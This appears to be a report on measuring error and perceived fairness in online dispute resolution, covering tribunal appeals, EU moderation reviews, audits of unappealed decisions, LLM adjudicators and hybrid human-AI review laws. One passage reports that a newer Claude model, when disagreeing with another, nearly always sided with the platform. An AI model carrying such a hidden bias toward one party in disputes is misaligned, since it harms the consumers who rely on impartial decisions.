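People with the strongest complaints are the most likely to pursue them, particularly when appealing is expensive. The share of appeals that succeed will therefore usually be higher than the share of all decisions that are wrong. The success rate of appeals can also change a lot when the mix of complaints changes, even if the decisions stay the same. Requests to the Civil Resolution Tribunal to cancel default and non-compliance rulings, across all types of claim, are a good example.

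| Year | Granted | Refused | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 | 38 | 83 | 31% |
| 2020/21 | 48 | 81 | 37% |
| 2021/22 | 72 | 46 | 61% |
| 2022/23 | 51 | 16 | 76% |
| 2023/24 | 47 | 9 | 84% |
| 2024/25 | 73 | 10 | 88% |

The rate in the last column nearly tripled mainly because refusals fell from 83 to 10, while the number of successful requests went up and down. Perhaps people with weak grounds stopped asking, or members became more lenient. We can't tell which from the totals, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the tribunal's default rulings got worse.

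Some decisions are reversed without anyone finding an error. eBay automatically granted every first appeal against an unpaid-item strike, and in British Columbia every notice of objection cancelled the tribunal's decision without anyone reviewing it.

The objection route could still have produced excellent evidence. If a case went to trial in the Provincial Court, the judge learned what the tribunal had decided only when the trial was over, so the judge gave very nearly a blind second opinion. Parties filed 666 objections before the route closed, though many of those disputes may never have reached trial. The tribunal's yearly statistics give the number of objections but not how the judges ruled. Matching the two sets of decisions would have shown how often a judge and a tribunal member disagreed about the same dispute, at least for cases that a loser cared enough to reopen.

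### Europe's reviews of moderation decisions

The largest published set of reversals comes from social media. Platforms use both software and staff to decide which posts to remove and which accounts to suspend. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can contest these decisions within the platform and also take them to a certified out-of-court settlement body, where people examine them independently. This arrangement is close to a marketplace where software decides and staff hear complaints, although the disputes are not about purchases.

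Users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal complaint systems in two years, and the platforms overturned about 30 percent of them, according to Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents these almost 50 million reversals as a success for users' rights. They were a success for the users who complained, but they don't show how many uncontested decisions were wrong. A reversal also doesn't prove that the original decision was a mistake, because the platform may have restored the post just to get rid of the complaint.

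Appeals Centre Europe, a settlement body, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, found about 12,400 eligible, and decided 10,285, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its staff compare the platform's decision with the platform's own policies, taking human rights into account. In the cases where they could review the content, they overturned 1,714 decisions and upheld 1,193, a reversal rate of 59 percent. In the other 7,378 cases, the platform did not send the content, and the centre ruled for the user by default.

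Counting the defaults as reversals would raise the rate to 88 percent. The centre's first report, for November 2024 to August 2025, combined defaults and reversals when it announced that more than three-quarters of its decisions had gone against the platforms. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* quotes the announcement, which explains that the figure includes cases where the platform sent nothing. The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases* reports YouTube's objection that the centre had not reviewed all the content. The objection is reasonable as a point about the arithmetic but awkward for YouTube to make, because it sent its first pieces of content only after that report came out.

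Outsiders cannot tell from a default whether the platform was right. The centre's true reversal rate could be anywhere from 17 percent, if the platforms were right in all 7,378 defaults, to 88 percent, if they were wrong in all of them. Most of the uncertainty comes from account suspensions. People who have already lost their accounts have little to lose by complaining, and suspensions made up 44 percent of eligible disputes. But the platforms supplied the content in fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 such cases. The centre overturned 35 percent of the suspensions for which it had the content, a rate that could be too low for suspensions overall if platforms mostly sent content in cases they were confident about.

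The 59 percent also depends heavily on one kind of complaint. Nearly half of the reviewed cases, 1,433 of 2,907, concerned posts that a platform had left up after someone reported them as hate speech. The centre disagreed with the platform in 70 percent of these cases and in 48 percent of the rest. It attributes its busiest month partly to "strong engagement from user groups", and an organised group can choose the clearest examples to submit. If such groups submit more cases next year, the overall rate may rise even if platforms moderate as they do now.

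Settlement bodies must also decide how to count cases that end early. Suppose users bring 100 disputes. The platform restores 30 posts as soon as the body asks about them, users drop 10 complaints, and the body overturns 24 of the remaining 60 decisions. The reversal rate is 40 percent if only decided cases count, 60 percent (54 of 90) if concessions count as reversals, and 54 percent if the total also includes dropped complaints. Leaving out concessions understates the platform's errors, because it will probably concede its most obvious mistakes first, while counting every concession as a mistake overstates them. If settlement bodies published the number of cases decided, conceded and dropped, readers could calculate any of these rates.

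Appeals Centre Europe's decisions are not binding, so a reversal may not correct anything, and platforms do not consistently report whether they have followed the decisions. Some platforms do comply. In December 2025, for example, a Czech photographer complained that Facebook had removed an artistic nude even though the nipples were blurred, as the rules required. The centre overturned the removal, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

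The table sets the published appeal figures side by side, including those for eBay and Taobao from the marketplace studies.

| Decisions | Share challenged | Share of challenges that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Resolution Tribunal, small claims, 2021/22 | About 13% | Objections cancelled the decision automatically |
| Civil Resolution Tribunal, small claims, 2024/25 | About 1.7% | Not published |
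| Civil Resolution Tribunal, default and non-compliance rulings, 2024/25 | About 8% | 88% |
| eBay disputes that agents decided | About 20% | Not given |
| eBay unpaid-item strikes | Not given | All first appeals, automatically |
| Taobao jury decisions | Under 0.02% | Not given |
| Social media moderation, appeals inside the platform | Not given | About 30% |
| Social media moderation, Appeals Centre Europe | Not given | 59% of the cases it could review |

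### Auditing the decisions nobody appealed

None of the operators of these systems has published what share of unappealed decisions are wrong. An operator can estimate this by having experienced people decide a random sample of those cases again.

Suppose an operator makes 10,000 decisions. The losing parties appeal 500, and reviewers reverse 200. The operator then draws 400 of the 9,500 unappealed decisions at random, and the auditors find 24 of them wrong, or 6 percent. The estimate for all unappealed decisions is

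9,500 × 24 ÷ 400 = 570 errors.

With the 200 that reviewers reversed, there were 770 errors in total, and the appeals fixed

200 ÷ 770 ≈ 26 percent.

The overall error rate is 7.7 percent. Someone with only the appeal figures could have estimated it at 2 percent by dividing the 200 reversals by all decisions, or at 40 percent by dividing them by the number of appeals.

The estimate depends on several assumptions, including that the files are drawn truly at random, so staff cannot leave out long or incomplete ones. With 400 files, the usual 95 percent margin is about 2.3 points either way, which puts the number of uncorrected errors anywhere from about 350 to 790 and the share of errors that appeals fixed between 20 and 36 percent. Cutting the margin to one point would take about 2,200 files.

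The calculation also assumes that all 200 reversals were right and that none of the 300 rejected appeals should have succeeded. This matters less, because if 30 of the rejected appeals should have succeeded, the share of errors fixed drops only from 26 to 25 percent.

A much bigger danger is that the auditors make mistakes. Most of the decisions they check are correct, so even a low rate of wrongly faulting correct decisions will produce many false alarms. If that rate is 3 percent, false alarms would account for almost half of the 24 errors the auditors reported. The true number of uncorrected errors would then be about 290 instead of 570, and appeals would have fixed about 40 percent of all errors.

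Auditors will miss other errors because the evidence never reached the file, for example when a borrower had repaid a loan but never registered. For defaults, auditors therefore have to contact the people involved as well as read the file.

### When two people read the same file

It is easy to measure how often auditors disagree, even though it is hard to know how often they are wrong. If two auditors decide the same files separately and differ on 10 percent of them, a 6 percent error rate that either one reports is weak evidence of how many decisions are wrong. No operator of an online dispute system seems to have published such a test for its own adjudicators.

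Taobao's juries give a rough idea of how often people disagree about ordinary purchase disputes. In the median case, a third of the jurors voted for the losing side. Two random jurors from such a panel would agree about 56 percent of the time (two-thirds squared plus one-third squared). The jurors were volunteers who voted quickly, so trained staff following written rules should agree more often.

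Legal researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), three people rated 50 mediation cases. Their average kappa was 0.34 on how satisfied the parties were, 0.53 on how far the parties had reached consensus, and 0.61 on the risk that the parties would end up in court. On a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, 0.34 would mean that two raters agreed about 67 percent of the time, and 0.61 about 81 percent. These results suggest that people differ much more over impressions than over likely consequences, though rating a mediation is not the same as deciding who wins.

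Agreement is higher when the answer is in the text. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two people judged whether short summaries contained claims that their source documents did not support, a task close to checking a draft decision against the evidence. They agreed on 88 percent of 41 summaries from one collection and 83 percent of 100 from another. These cases were harder than usual because they judged only summaries on which an earlier human label and two language models did not all agree.

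A sensible audit would have two people decide each sampled file without seeing the original decision or each other's answer. A third person can then examine the files where the three decisions don't all agree. Some files will still be disputed, so the operator should report those separately instead of labelling them "right" or "wrong".

### Testing language models against human decisions

Researchers usually test a language model as an adjudicator by giving it old cases and counting how often it reaches the human result. The score depends heavily on which cases they choose. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) used American court cases on which the judges had disagreed. It made 10,000 calls to each of three models, asking which party should prevail. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 matched the court slightly more than half the time, and Gemini 1.5 did worse.

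This result is less bad than it sounds because, according to the study, a good model should score only slightly above 50 percent on questions that split expert judges. All three models are also much less capable than those available in December 2026. A newer model might argue such cases much better but still not match the majority much more often, because the majority's view on a close question depends partly on which judges heard the case.

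The three models agreed with one another more often than with the court, which may be the more lasting finding. The study suggests that similar training material and methods could explain this. Whatever the cause, an operator that uses a second model to check the first should not treat their agreement as two independent opinions.

The mediation study compared models with people on the same ratings. On satisfaction, the best model, DeepSeek-V3, had a kappa of 0.36 with the majority vote of three human raters, while GPT-4o had 0.30 and GLM-4-Plus 0.23. The human raters, compared with one another in pairs, had a kappa of 0.34. This comparison favours the models because a majority vote smooths out individual quirks, so DeepSeek's slightly higher figure doesn't show that it was as good as a human rater. A fairer test would compare each person with the majority of the others.

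Agreement between two models can also hide a bias. In the experiment that Wolters Kluwer reported, the two versions of Claude agreed on most of the consumer disputes, but when they disagreed, the newer one nearly always sided with the platform. An operator should therefore check who wins when two decision-makers disagree, as well as how often they disagree.

Scores also need a baseline, because in some kinds of dispute one side nearly always wins. If complainants won 90 percent of the cases in a sample, a program that always sided with the complainant would match the human decisions 90 percent of the time without reading anything. *DRAssist* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) tested several models and prompting methods as assistants to a human judge in automobile-insurance and domain-name disputes, and compared them with simpler methods. The eBay study compared its prediction model with guessing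 the seller every time.

Agreement with a person is an imperfect measure of whether a model is right. The study of summaries tested this directly. When its two models agreed with each other but contradicted the original human label, the new human judges sided with the models 71 percent of the time in one collection and 87 percent in the other. The usual scoring would have counted all of those cases as model errors. However, the study accepted the label without further checks whenever both models and the original human agreed, so it would have missed any mistake that all three shared.

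Choosing a model by how often it agrees with human adjudicators can favor a less accurate model. Suppose adjudicators decide 90 percent of yes-or-no cases correctly. A model that never makes a mistake will agree with them in 90 percent of cases, while a model that copies their decisions exactly, including the mistakes, will agree in every case but be right in only 90 percent.

A marketplace operator can get around this by testing on disputes where the answer came out later, because the carrier eventually found the parcel, the buyer admitted that it had arrived, or the bank confirmed a payment. The operator can then score the software and the human staff against the same facts and find out which is wrong more often. These cases are not typical, however, and they are useless for questions like the hot tub.

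## Testing whether parties find a mixed procedure fair

Parties seldom see a system's error rates. They can judge only how the system treated them, so researchers ask them how fair they found the procedure. Most experiments compare a human decision-maker with an algorithm. A few recent ones add a hybrid procedure, in which software recommends an outcome and a person makes the final decision. In the largest of these, people rated the hybrid about as fair as a purely human procedure, even when they read that the person had only briefly reviewed the case.

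### What the questionnaires ask

Questionnaires on procedural justice usually cover voice, neutrality, respect, trust and understanding. The table gives a typical question for each, and one way a bad procedure could still score well on it.

| Topic | Typical question | How a bad procedure can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Could you tell your side of the story? | The form has a large text box that nobody reads |
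| Neutrality | Did the decision-maker treat both sides alike? | One rule applies to everyone but suits sellers better |
| Respect | Did the staff and messages treat you politely? | The template letters are courteous |
| Trust | Did the decision-maker try to reach the right result? | The party has to guess at motives |
| Understanding | Did the decision-maker understand your position? Did you understand the reasons? | The reasons are clear but rest on a misread date |

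*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) gives two reasons why people value voice, the chance to speak before a decision is made. What they say may change the result, and being allowed to speak shows that the authority takes them seriously. The second reason helps to explain why people can find a hearing fair even if it had little influence on the decision. But a hearing that looks like a sham won't have the same effect, because people need to feel that somebody listened.

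The two questions about understanding should stay separate. An electrician can follow every line of an award and see from it that the arbitrator misread the contract. In *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness*, Rasel, Amlan and colleagues (2025) describe earlier research that similarly separates informational fairness (whether people got enough information about the process) from procedural fairness and from an overall judgment.

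People can also interpret the same fairness question differently when rating a person than when rating a program. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) cites research in which people judged the fairness of human managers by their authority and the fairness of algorithms by their efficiency and objectivity. If a human and an algorithm both score 5 out of 7, the two scores may reflect different qualities.

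### Keeping fairness apart from winning

Losers tend to find a procedure less fair than winners do. Rasel and colleagues describe an experiment that compared five ways of explaining an algorithm's decision. The explanations generally helped people understand it, but their fairness ratings depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the style of explanation.

An operator who compares average ratings can choose the procedure that parties find less fair. Suppose half of all buyers win under the old procedure. Winners rate its fairness at 6 out of 7 and losers at 3, for an average of 4.5. Under the new procedure, 60 percent win, and winners rate its fairness at 5.8 and losers at 2.8. Both groups find the new procedure less fair, but the average rises to 4.6 because more buyers win.

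In an experiment, researchers can keep outcomes from affecting fairness ratings by giving everyone the same outcome. A live platform can compare winners under the old procedure with winners under the new one, and do the same for losers, but if the new procedure changes who wins, the two groups of winners had different cases to begin with. The platform can also ask parties before anyone knows the result, as the Civil Resolution Tribunal apparently does, but they can't yet say whether the reasons for the decision made sense.

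### Sela's studies of online mediation, arbitration and courts

Sela's 2018 comparison of software-powered and human-powered procedures is the closest in design to actual online dispute resolution. It covered mediation and arbitration, and measured how disputants experienced the procedure. *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* (Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, 2026) cites the study among research suggesting that reactions to AI depend partly on who controls the outcome.

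They also report that people viewed algorithms more favourably than humans in the early stages of a legal process and less favourably in the later ones. That pattern fits the design of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, where software handles the first questions and a person makes the final decision.

*Streamlining Justice* (Sela, 2016) describes an earlier experiment that tested designs for an online court used by people without lawyers. The judge and the litigant exchanged messages by text or video. The judge's medium affected the litigant's experience whichever medium the litigant used. The best combination was a judge on video and a litigant who typed, which did better than both two-way video and two-way text, the usual design.

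Recording a short video is probably an easy improvement. But a judge can record one without reading the file any more carefully, so ratings can rise even if decisions are no better.

### A camera refund, bail and a prison sentence

In 2022 Chen and colleagues published two experiments with American participants. In the first, 1,710 people each read one of three stories about a man called John Smith. In the story closest to online dispute resolution, John buys a $2,500 camera online and finds what looks like a smudge on the lens. The retailer refuses a refund, and John takes the claim to arbitration. In another story he asks for bail on a drug charge, and in the third he asks for a lighter sentence for manslaughter. John loses in all three, which keeps the outcome constant.

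Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, and the stories described both as highly competent. The researchers also varied whether John had a hearing and whether outsiders could trace how each factor had affected the result. When the algorithm was the decision-maker, a hearing meant that John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words for the algorithm. Participants then rated how much they agreed that the procedure was fair, from 1 to 7.

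The algorithm scored 0.47 points lower on average, a difference called the human-AI fairness gap. The averages below follow from the study's published regression results.

| John's case | Human decides | Algorithm decides | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
| Sentencing | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The fairness gap between human and algorithmic decision-makers seems to grow with the stakes, but its variation across the three cases could easily be chance. The type of case affected ratings much more than whether a human or an algorithm decided it. Participants rated a human arbitrator who refused the camera refund as less fair than an algorithm that refused bail. Perhaps they thought John deserved the refund, or disliked purchase terms that forced him into arbitration. If a marketplace's fairness scores differ from a court's, the difference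 may therefore be due more to the disputes than to the software.

The second experiment used only the bail story, with 5,086 participants, and the gap was 0.58 points. A hearing raised ratings by 0.29 and traceable reasoning by 0.30. Together these almost exactly cancel the penalty for using an algorithm:

−0.578 + 0.287 + 0.295 ≈ 0.

An algorithm that offers a hearing and traceable reasoning would therefore score about the same as a human who offers neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting". But participants valued both features about as much when the judge was human, so a human judge who also offers them keeps the full lead over the algorithm. Whether offsetting is enough depends on what the parties would otherwise get. An algorithm that offers a hearing may well be an improvement for the buyer of 60-dollar headphones, who would not otherwise get a hearing before a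 judge, but it would not be an improvement in a court that already holds hearings.

In the second experiment, participants' lower estimates of the algorithm's accuracy accounted for about 29 percent of the gap, doubts about its thoroughness for 27 percent, doubts that it understood John's perspective for 12 percent, and voice for only 2 percent. Distrust of the algorithm's competence seems to have mattered more than the lack of a sympathetic listener, even though the story had told participants that the algorithm was very accurate.

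This explanation is less certain than the gap itself, because the researchers could not assign beliefs at random. Someone who dislikes algorithms might rate them lower on both accuracy and fairness. For the voice question, participants had to judge whether John felt he had a good opportunity to make his arguments, which is hard to guess. A person with a real claim might care much more about that opportunity. Around a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had a hearing, so the hearing's effect on attentive readers may have been larger than 0.29.

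### Reasons about the party's own case

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, studied written reasons for decisions with 4,250 participants in Germany. Each participant read about an asylum seeker's request for a transfer, a mother's application for a daycare place and a student's application to a master's program. The ten groups of just over 400 participants differed in whether officials or an automated system decided and in the reasons given for the decision.

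Some groups got no reasons, and others were told only that the decision followed the applicable regulations. A third version listed the general criteria. The two fullest versions applied those criteria to the person, one by explaining what had led to the result and the other by describing what would have changed it. These individual reasons raised fairness ratings compared with no reasons and with general criteria. Ratings rose more for automated decisions than for human ones, so the gap between them narrowed and in some cases effectively closed.

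In the American bail experiment, by contrast, traceable reasoning helped humans and algorithms about equally. The results probably differ because the American participants only read that the reasoning was easy to follow, while the German participants saw actual reasons.

For the headphone buyer, a reason of the last kind might be that eBay would have paid the refund if the carrier had not recorded a delivery to the buyer's address. The buyer can act on that, for example by checking whether the address was right. Language models can write such reasons for every case at almost no cost. But participants in the German experiment could not check the reasons they read, so reasons based on a misread receipt might have scored just as well.

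### Adding a human reviewer

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues tested a hybrid procedure in two experiments with 7,651 participants in total (*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, 2026). Participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The human's review was thorough in some versions and brief in others, according to a University of Hong Kong announcement for a talk of the same title (2026).

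Participants again rated the algorithm alone less fair than the human. They rated the hybrid no less fair than the human, even when the person involved in the hybrid did very little.

The sample was large enough to take this result seriously. If participants were spread evenly over the five conditions (the algorithm alone, a thorough or brief human alone, and either human with the algorithm), each condition had about 1,500 people. If their ratings also varied as much as those in the 2022 bail experiment, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions would be about 0.13 points. If most of a half-point gap had remained under the hybrid procedure, it would very probably have been detected.

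Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, got a similar result with 264 participants, who rated the fairness of a legal decision after reading that it came from a human, an AI or both. They rated the AI judge significantly lower than the human judge on procedural fairness and on how the judge treated people, and rated the hybrid about the same as the human. But this study is much weaker evidence that no gap remained between the hybrid and human judges, because with about 88 people in each group, a difference of up to 0.3 standard deviations could be chance. The entire human-AI gap in the 2022 experiments was only about 0.24 to 0.33 standard deviations.

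The average result also combines different results for different groups. In the 2026 study, the hybrid closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Earlier announcements of the same research emphasized other comparisons. The Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), which covers the first experiment, reports that Black participants saw a smaller difference between human and robot courts than White participants did. By March 2026, the researchers reported that Black participants rated the hybrid courts as less fair than White participants did.

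These findings are compatible. People who don't much trust human judges have less reason to prefer them to an algorithm, and less reason to feel reassured when a judge approves the algorithm's recommendation. This explanation is a guess, and results for small groups are less certain. If Black liberals made up 5 percent of the sample, there would have been only about 76 in each condition. Still, an operator who reports a single average could easily miss the people whom human review does not reassure.

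Other research suggests that people sometimes do care how much work the human does. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach asked about predictive policing, school admissions and refugee placement, and found that fully automated decisions got the lowest fairness scores. Langenbach's summary of the same work, *How Does the Computerization of Decision Making Affect Perceptions of Fairness?*, reports that people rated decisions fairest when humans used an algorithm but stayed highly involved. An earlier review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), describes a study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but not as fair as purely human ones.

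We therefore can't conclude that people never notice a superficial review. They may expect more personal attention from an official placing a refugee than from a judge, or the wording of the stories may explain the difference. But the 2026 study tested courts and arbitration, so it is the better guide for dispute resolution.

The right to contest a decision needs to be tested separately from human oversight. Rasel and colleagues list both among the influences on perceived fairness, and the 2021 review reports that algorithms seemed fairer when people had some control over the outcome. A buyer has that control if they can reject a proposed 30-dollar refund, but not if a hidden reviewer checks the decision, however good the review is. If an operator introduces an appeal button and a reviewer on the same day and ratings rise, it will not know which one the parties valued.

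### Human-washing

Chen and colleagues warn that their 2026 result creates a risk of human-washing, the use of nominal human review to make a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. An operator could do this without intending to, by hiring reviewers, giving them too many cases, and then taking the high fairness scores as proof that the arrangement works.

Suppose three platforms each decide 1,000 claims. The first two use the same software, which gets 100 claims wrong. Reviewers on the first platform correct 70 of those errors, leaving 30. Reviewers on the second hurry and correct five, leaving 95. The third platform has better software that makes 20 errors, and it tells users that no person checks the decisions. If users react as the participants in the 2026 experiments did, they will rate the first two platforms equally fair and the third least fair, even though it leaves the fewest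 errors.

Fairness ratings therefore cannot show whether human oversight is careful. An operator that relies on them has little reason to pay for careful review, since a quick review gets the same rating and costs less.

The participants may have been reasonable, since a brief review may be good enough for a simple case and nothing in the experiment let them see whether the reviewer had missed a mistake. But parties to a real dispute usually know even less. The participants at least read how thorough the review was, whereas a contractor who uses the AI Arbitrator gets a signed award without the software's draft.

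The researchers were partly optimistic about the result. In the talk announcements, they suggest that courts may be able to delegate tasks to algorithms without losing perceived fairness, provided a human still reviews them. If the software is accurate and the reviewer competent, this is good news, because public suspicion needn't block a useful system. Reassuring people this way does harm only when the decisions are bad, and the fairness ratings don't measure whether they are.

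### Choosing an algorithm and liking a person's decision

People can also choose one kind of decision-maker and then prefer the other's decisions. For *Ruled by robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) ran an online experiment with real money. Participants first earned tokens by a coin toss, by counting zeros in a grid, and by solving a puzzle from an intelligence test. They did not know the exact cash value of each kind of token, which varied between 1 and 6 cents.

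The researchers then paired the participants and let each one choose whether a human or an algorithm would divide the pair's earnings. If the two disagreed, one of their choices was picked at random. The human was a stranger with no stake in the result, and the algorithm was trained on decisions people made in an earlier study.

More than 60 percent of participants chose the algorithm. Fear of bias doesn't seem to explain this preference, because it held whether or not the human had information that could lead to favouritism. Yet participants were slightly more satisfied with decisions by humans, whatever the division was. Their satisfaction depended most on their own financial interest and their ideas about fairness. They tolerated a division they disagreed with if it followed some recognizable principle, such as equal shares or rewards for effort, and reacted very badly to one that followed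 none.

The experiment did not test a hybrid procedure, and dividing a few tokens has no correct answer, unlike a dispute over a lost parcel. Even so, the American Arbitration Association should not use the share of parties who opt in to the AI Arbitrator to measure how fair they will find it.

### Why perceived fairness still matters

A high fairness score can have practical value even if it is weak evidence of accuracy. Research on courts and other authorities suggests that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair, and that litigants who feel fairly treated are more likely to accept a decision. Henning and Langenbach point out that people who distrust automated decisions may not cooperate with them, even when the decisions are more accurate. Officials who expect that reaction may avoid a system that would make fewer mistakes.

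Perceived fairness probably matters more in a small-claims court than on eBay, because the court relies on the loser to pay, whereas eBay can transfer the money itself. Still, a seller who is angry about a decision may leave eBay.

The human-AI experiments mostly measured opinions, so the link between fairness ratings and behaviour is largely inferred from older research on human authorities. Operators of a real system could easily test this link by recording whether losing parties paid on time. If a brief human review raises fairness ratings but not payment rates, even the practical case for the review is weak.

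If people obey a decision only because they wrongly believe that someone examined it carefully, any error in it is harder to find, because a buyer who trusts the reviewer is less likely to appeal.

### Imagined cases and real disputes

The experiments on human and hybrid judges asked people to evaluate decisions in cases that were not their own. Participants who read about John's camera for a few minutes had not lost 2,500 dollars, waited six weeks or struggled to upload a photograph. Real disputants may care more about voice, and they will certainly care more about winning. Chugunova and Luhan came closer to a real dispute by using money that participants had earned, but the stakes were a few cents per token, far lower than in a wage deduction.

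Studies of real disputants are scarce. Resolution Systems Institute found few published studies of online dispute resolution in courts. One it lists is Gramatikov and Klaming's 2012 study of Dutch couples who divorced online. The European project described by CORDIS plans a comprehensive study of data from dispute platforms. This may help, but records of clicks and outcomes won't show how people felt unless the platforms also ask them.

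In business disputes, lawyers often advise on which procedure to use, and they may see AI differently from the public. A human signature that reassures a client may therefore not satisfy the client's lawyer. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite a survey in which dispute resolution professionals gave an average score of 3.94 to an online platform for communicating with the court and the other parties. They gave 2.18 to the use of AI to assist with case handling and decisions, which amounts to weak opposition.

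Attitudes may also change as people get used to AI. The 2022 study collected its data in September 2020 and March 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and described its algorithm in terms of statistics and machine learning. Much of the wider research also predates advanced language models. If doubts about accuracy explain much of the gap, experience with better software should narrow it. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy also say that AI is getting better at what people used to value only in humans. In one comparison they describe, evaluators who were not expert mediators judged a language model's messages at least as good as a human mediator's in 84 percent of cases.

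Both 2026 studies still found a gap, though their surveys may have been done well before publication. A widely reported scandal over invented evidence could make people more suspicious of AI judges, or years of correct refunds could make them less suspicious. An operator should therefore repeat its survey with the same wording every year and after any major change to the software.

### A fairness test on a live platform

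A good test would assign eligible cases at random to different procedures. A marketplace could keep letting software decide one group of disputes, with staff hearing appeals. In a second group, an agent would review each decision for two minutes before it took effect. In a third, the agent would review it for 15 minutes and open the evidence. Everyone should get an accurate description of the procedure and keep the right to appeal.

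The operator should survey both parties before and after the decision, and analyse buyers and sellers separately, since two people in the same dispute don't provide independent evidence about the procedure. Afterwards, it should ask each party whether the reasons dealt with their own evidence and who they think made the decision. If half the users in the second group believe no person was involved, their answers provide little evidence about human review.

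The number of answers needed for each procedure is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² ÷ d²,

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference of that size. With a standard deviation of 1.8, as in the 2022 bail experiment, detecting half a point takes about 200 answers per procedure, and detecting a quarter of a point takes about 810. If only 4 percent of people reply, as at the Civil Resolution Tribunal, 200 answers require 5,000 invitations. The operator also needs about 200 answers from any group whose reaction it wants to know separately, such as losing sellers or users of a particular ethnicity.

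The operator should also telephone a random sample of the parties who didn't reply and compare their answers with those of the parties who did. It should record what parties do afterwards, such as whether they pay, appeal or return to the site.

Finally, the operator should audit a random sample of decisions from all three groups. Suppose the 15-minute reviews leave 3 percent of decisions wrong and the two-minute reviews leave 8 percent, but both get a fairness rating of 5.1. That would show that users cannot tell a careful review from a hasty one, so the operator must measure review quality another way.

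## Meeting the legal rules on human review

Most laws on human review require a person to be available or involved but don't specify how careful the review must be. The laws differ mainly in how much they require.

| What the law demands | Main example | Who must comply | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that software helps decide | EU Directive 2025/2647 | Approved consumer dispute bodies | 20 September 2028 |
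| Review by a person, on request | The same directive, and Article 22 of the EU data protection regulation where it permits automated decisions | Dispute bodies, and anyone who handles personal data | 2028 and 2018 |
| A person in every decision | EU Digital Services Act, for complaints about content moderation | Online platforms, except small ones | 2024 |
| No delegation to AI | California's SB 574 | Arbitrators | Probably 1 January 2027 |

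The EU's AI Act doesn't fit into just one of these groups. It requires the organisation using a high-risk system to appoint people who can oversee it, but those people don't have to check every decision.

### Europe's new right to a human reviewer

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2647* (2025) amends a 2013 law on out-of-court bodies that handle disputes between consumers and traders. EU countries have until 20 March 2028 to pass national laws that carry it out, and must apply those laws from 20 September 2028. The directive covers only bodies that national authorities have approved and listed, so a marketplace's own claims process is normally not covered.

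A dispute body that uses "automated means" in its decision-making must tell the parties in advance, in clear terms. Either party can then ask for a human from the body to review the outcome, and the body must tell them about this right.

"Automated means" is broader than AI, so a fixed rule that refunds every buyer whose parcel has no tracking record would count. According to the directive's introduction, decision-making includes anything that influences whether the body takes a dispute or how the dispute ends, but excludes purely administrative or technical tasks. Software that assigns file numbers is therefore exempt, but software that drafts the outcome is covered even if an employee signs the draft.

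The directive requires reviewers to meet the standards of independence and skill that the 2013 law sets for people who decide disputes. These include legal knowledge, freedom from the parties' instructions and pay that doesn't depend on who wins. But the standards mostly protect reviewers from the parties, not from their own employer. A manager who wants to clear a backlog could discourage reviewers from changing the software's drafts without breaking the rule on parties' instructions. The directive also doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the employee who signed the first outcome. It allows bodies whose decision-makers work only for one trader, although it limits the data those bodies can see.

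The directive has almost no rules on how long a review must take or what information the reviewer must use. It sets no minimum time and doesn't require the reviewer to open the original evidence instead of a summary, see how the software reached its result, or write new reasons. It also doesn't specify how long a party has to request a review or whether the first outcome takes effect in the meantime. Individual countries can add such requirements because the directive sets only minimum standards.

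The wording leaves another gap for complaints that software rejects at the start. The duty to give notice seems to cover them, since deciding whether to take a dispute is part of decision-making. But the right to review applies to "the outcome of the ADR procedure" (alternative dispute resolution), and an ADR body could argue that a rejected complaint never went through a procedure or had an outcome.

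### Data protection and content complaints

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. An operator can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the operator relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

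In guidance finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that a decision can still count as "solely" automated if human review is only a token gesture. They said the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By analogy, a draft award might count as the decision if the signer nearly always follows it, though the court was not dealing with dispute resolution.

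In many purchase disputes, this protection also covers just one party, because it applies only to people. The headphone buyer could rely on it, but a seller that trades as a company could not.

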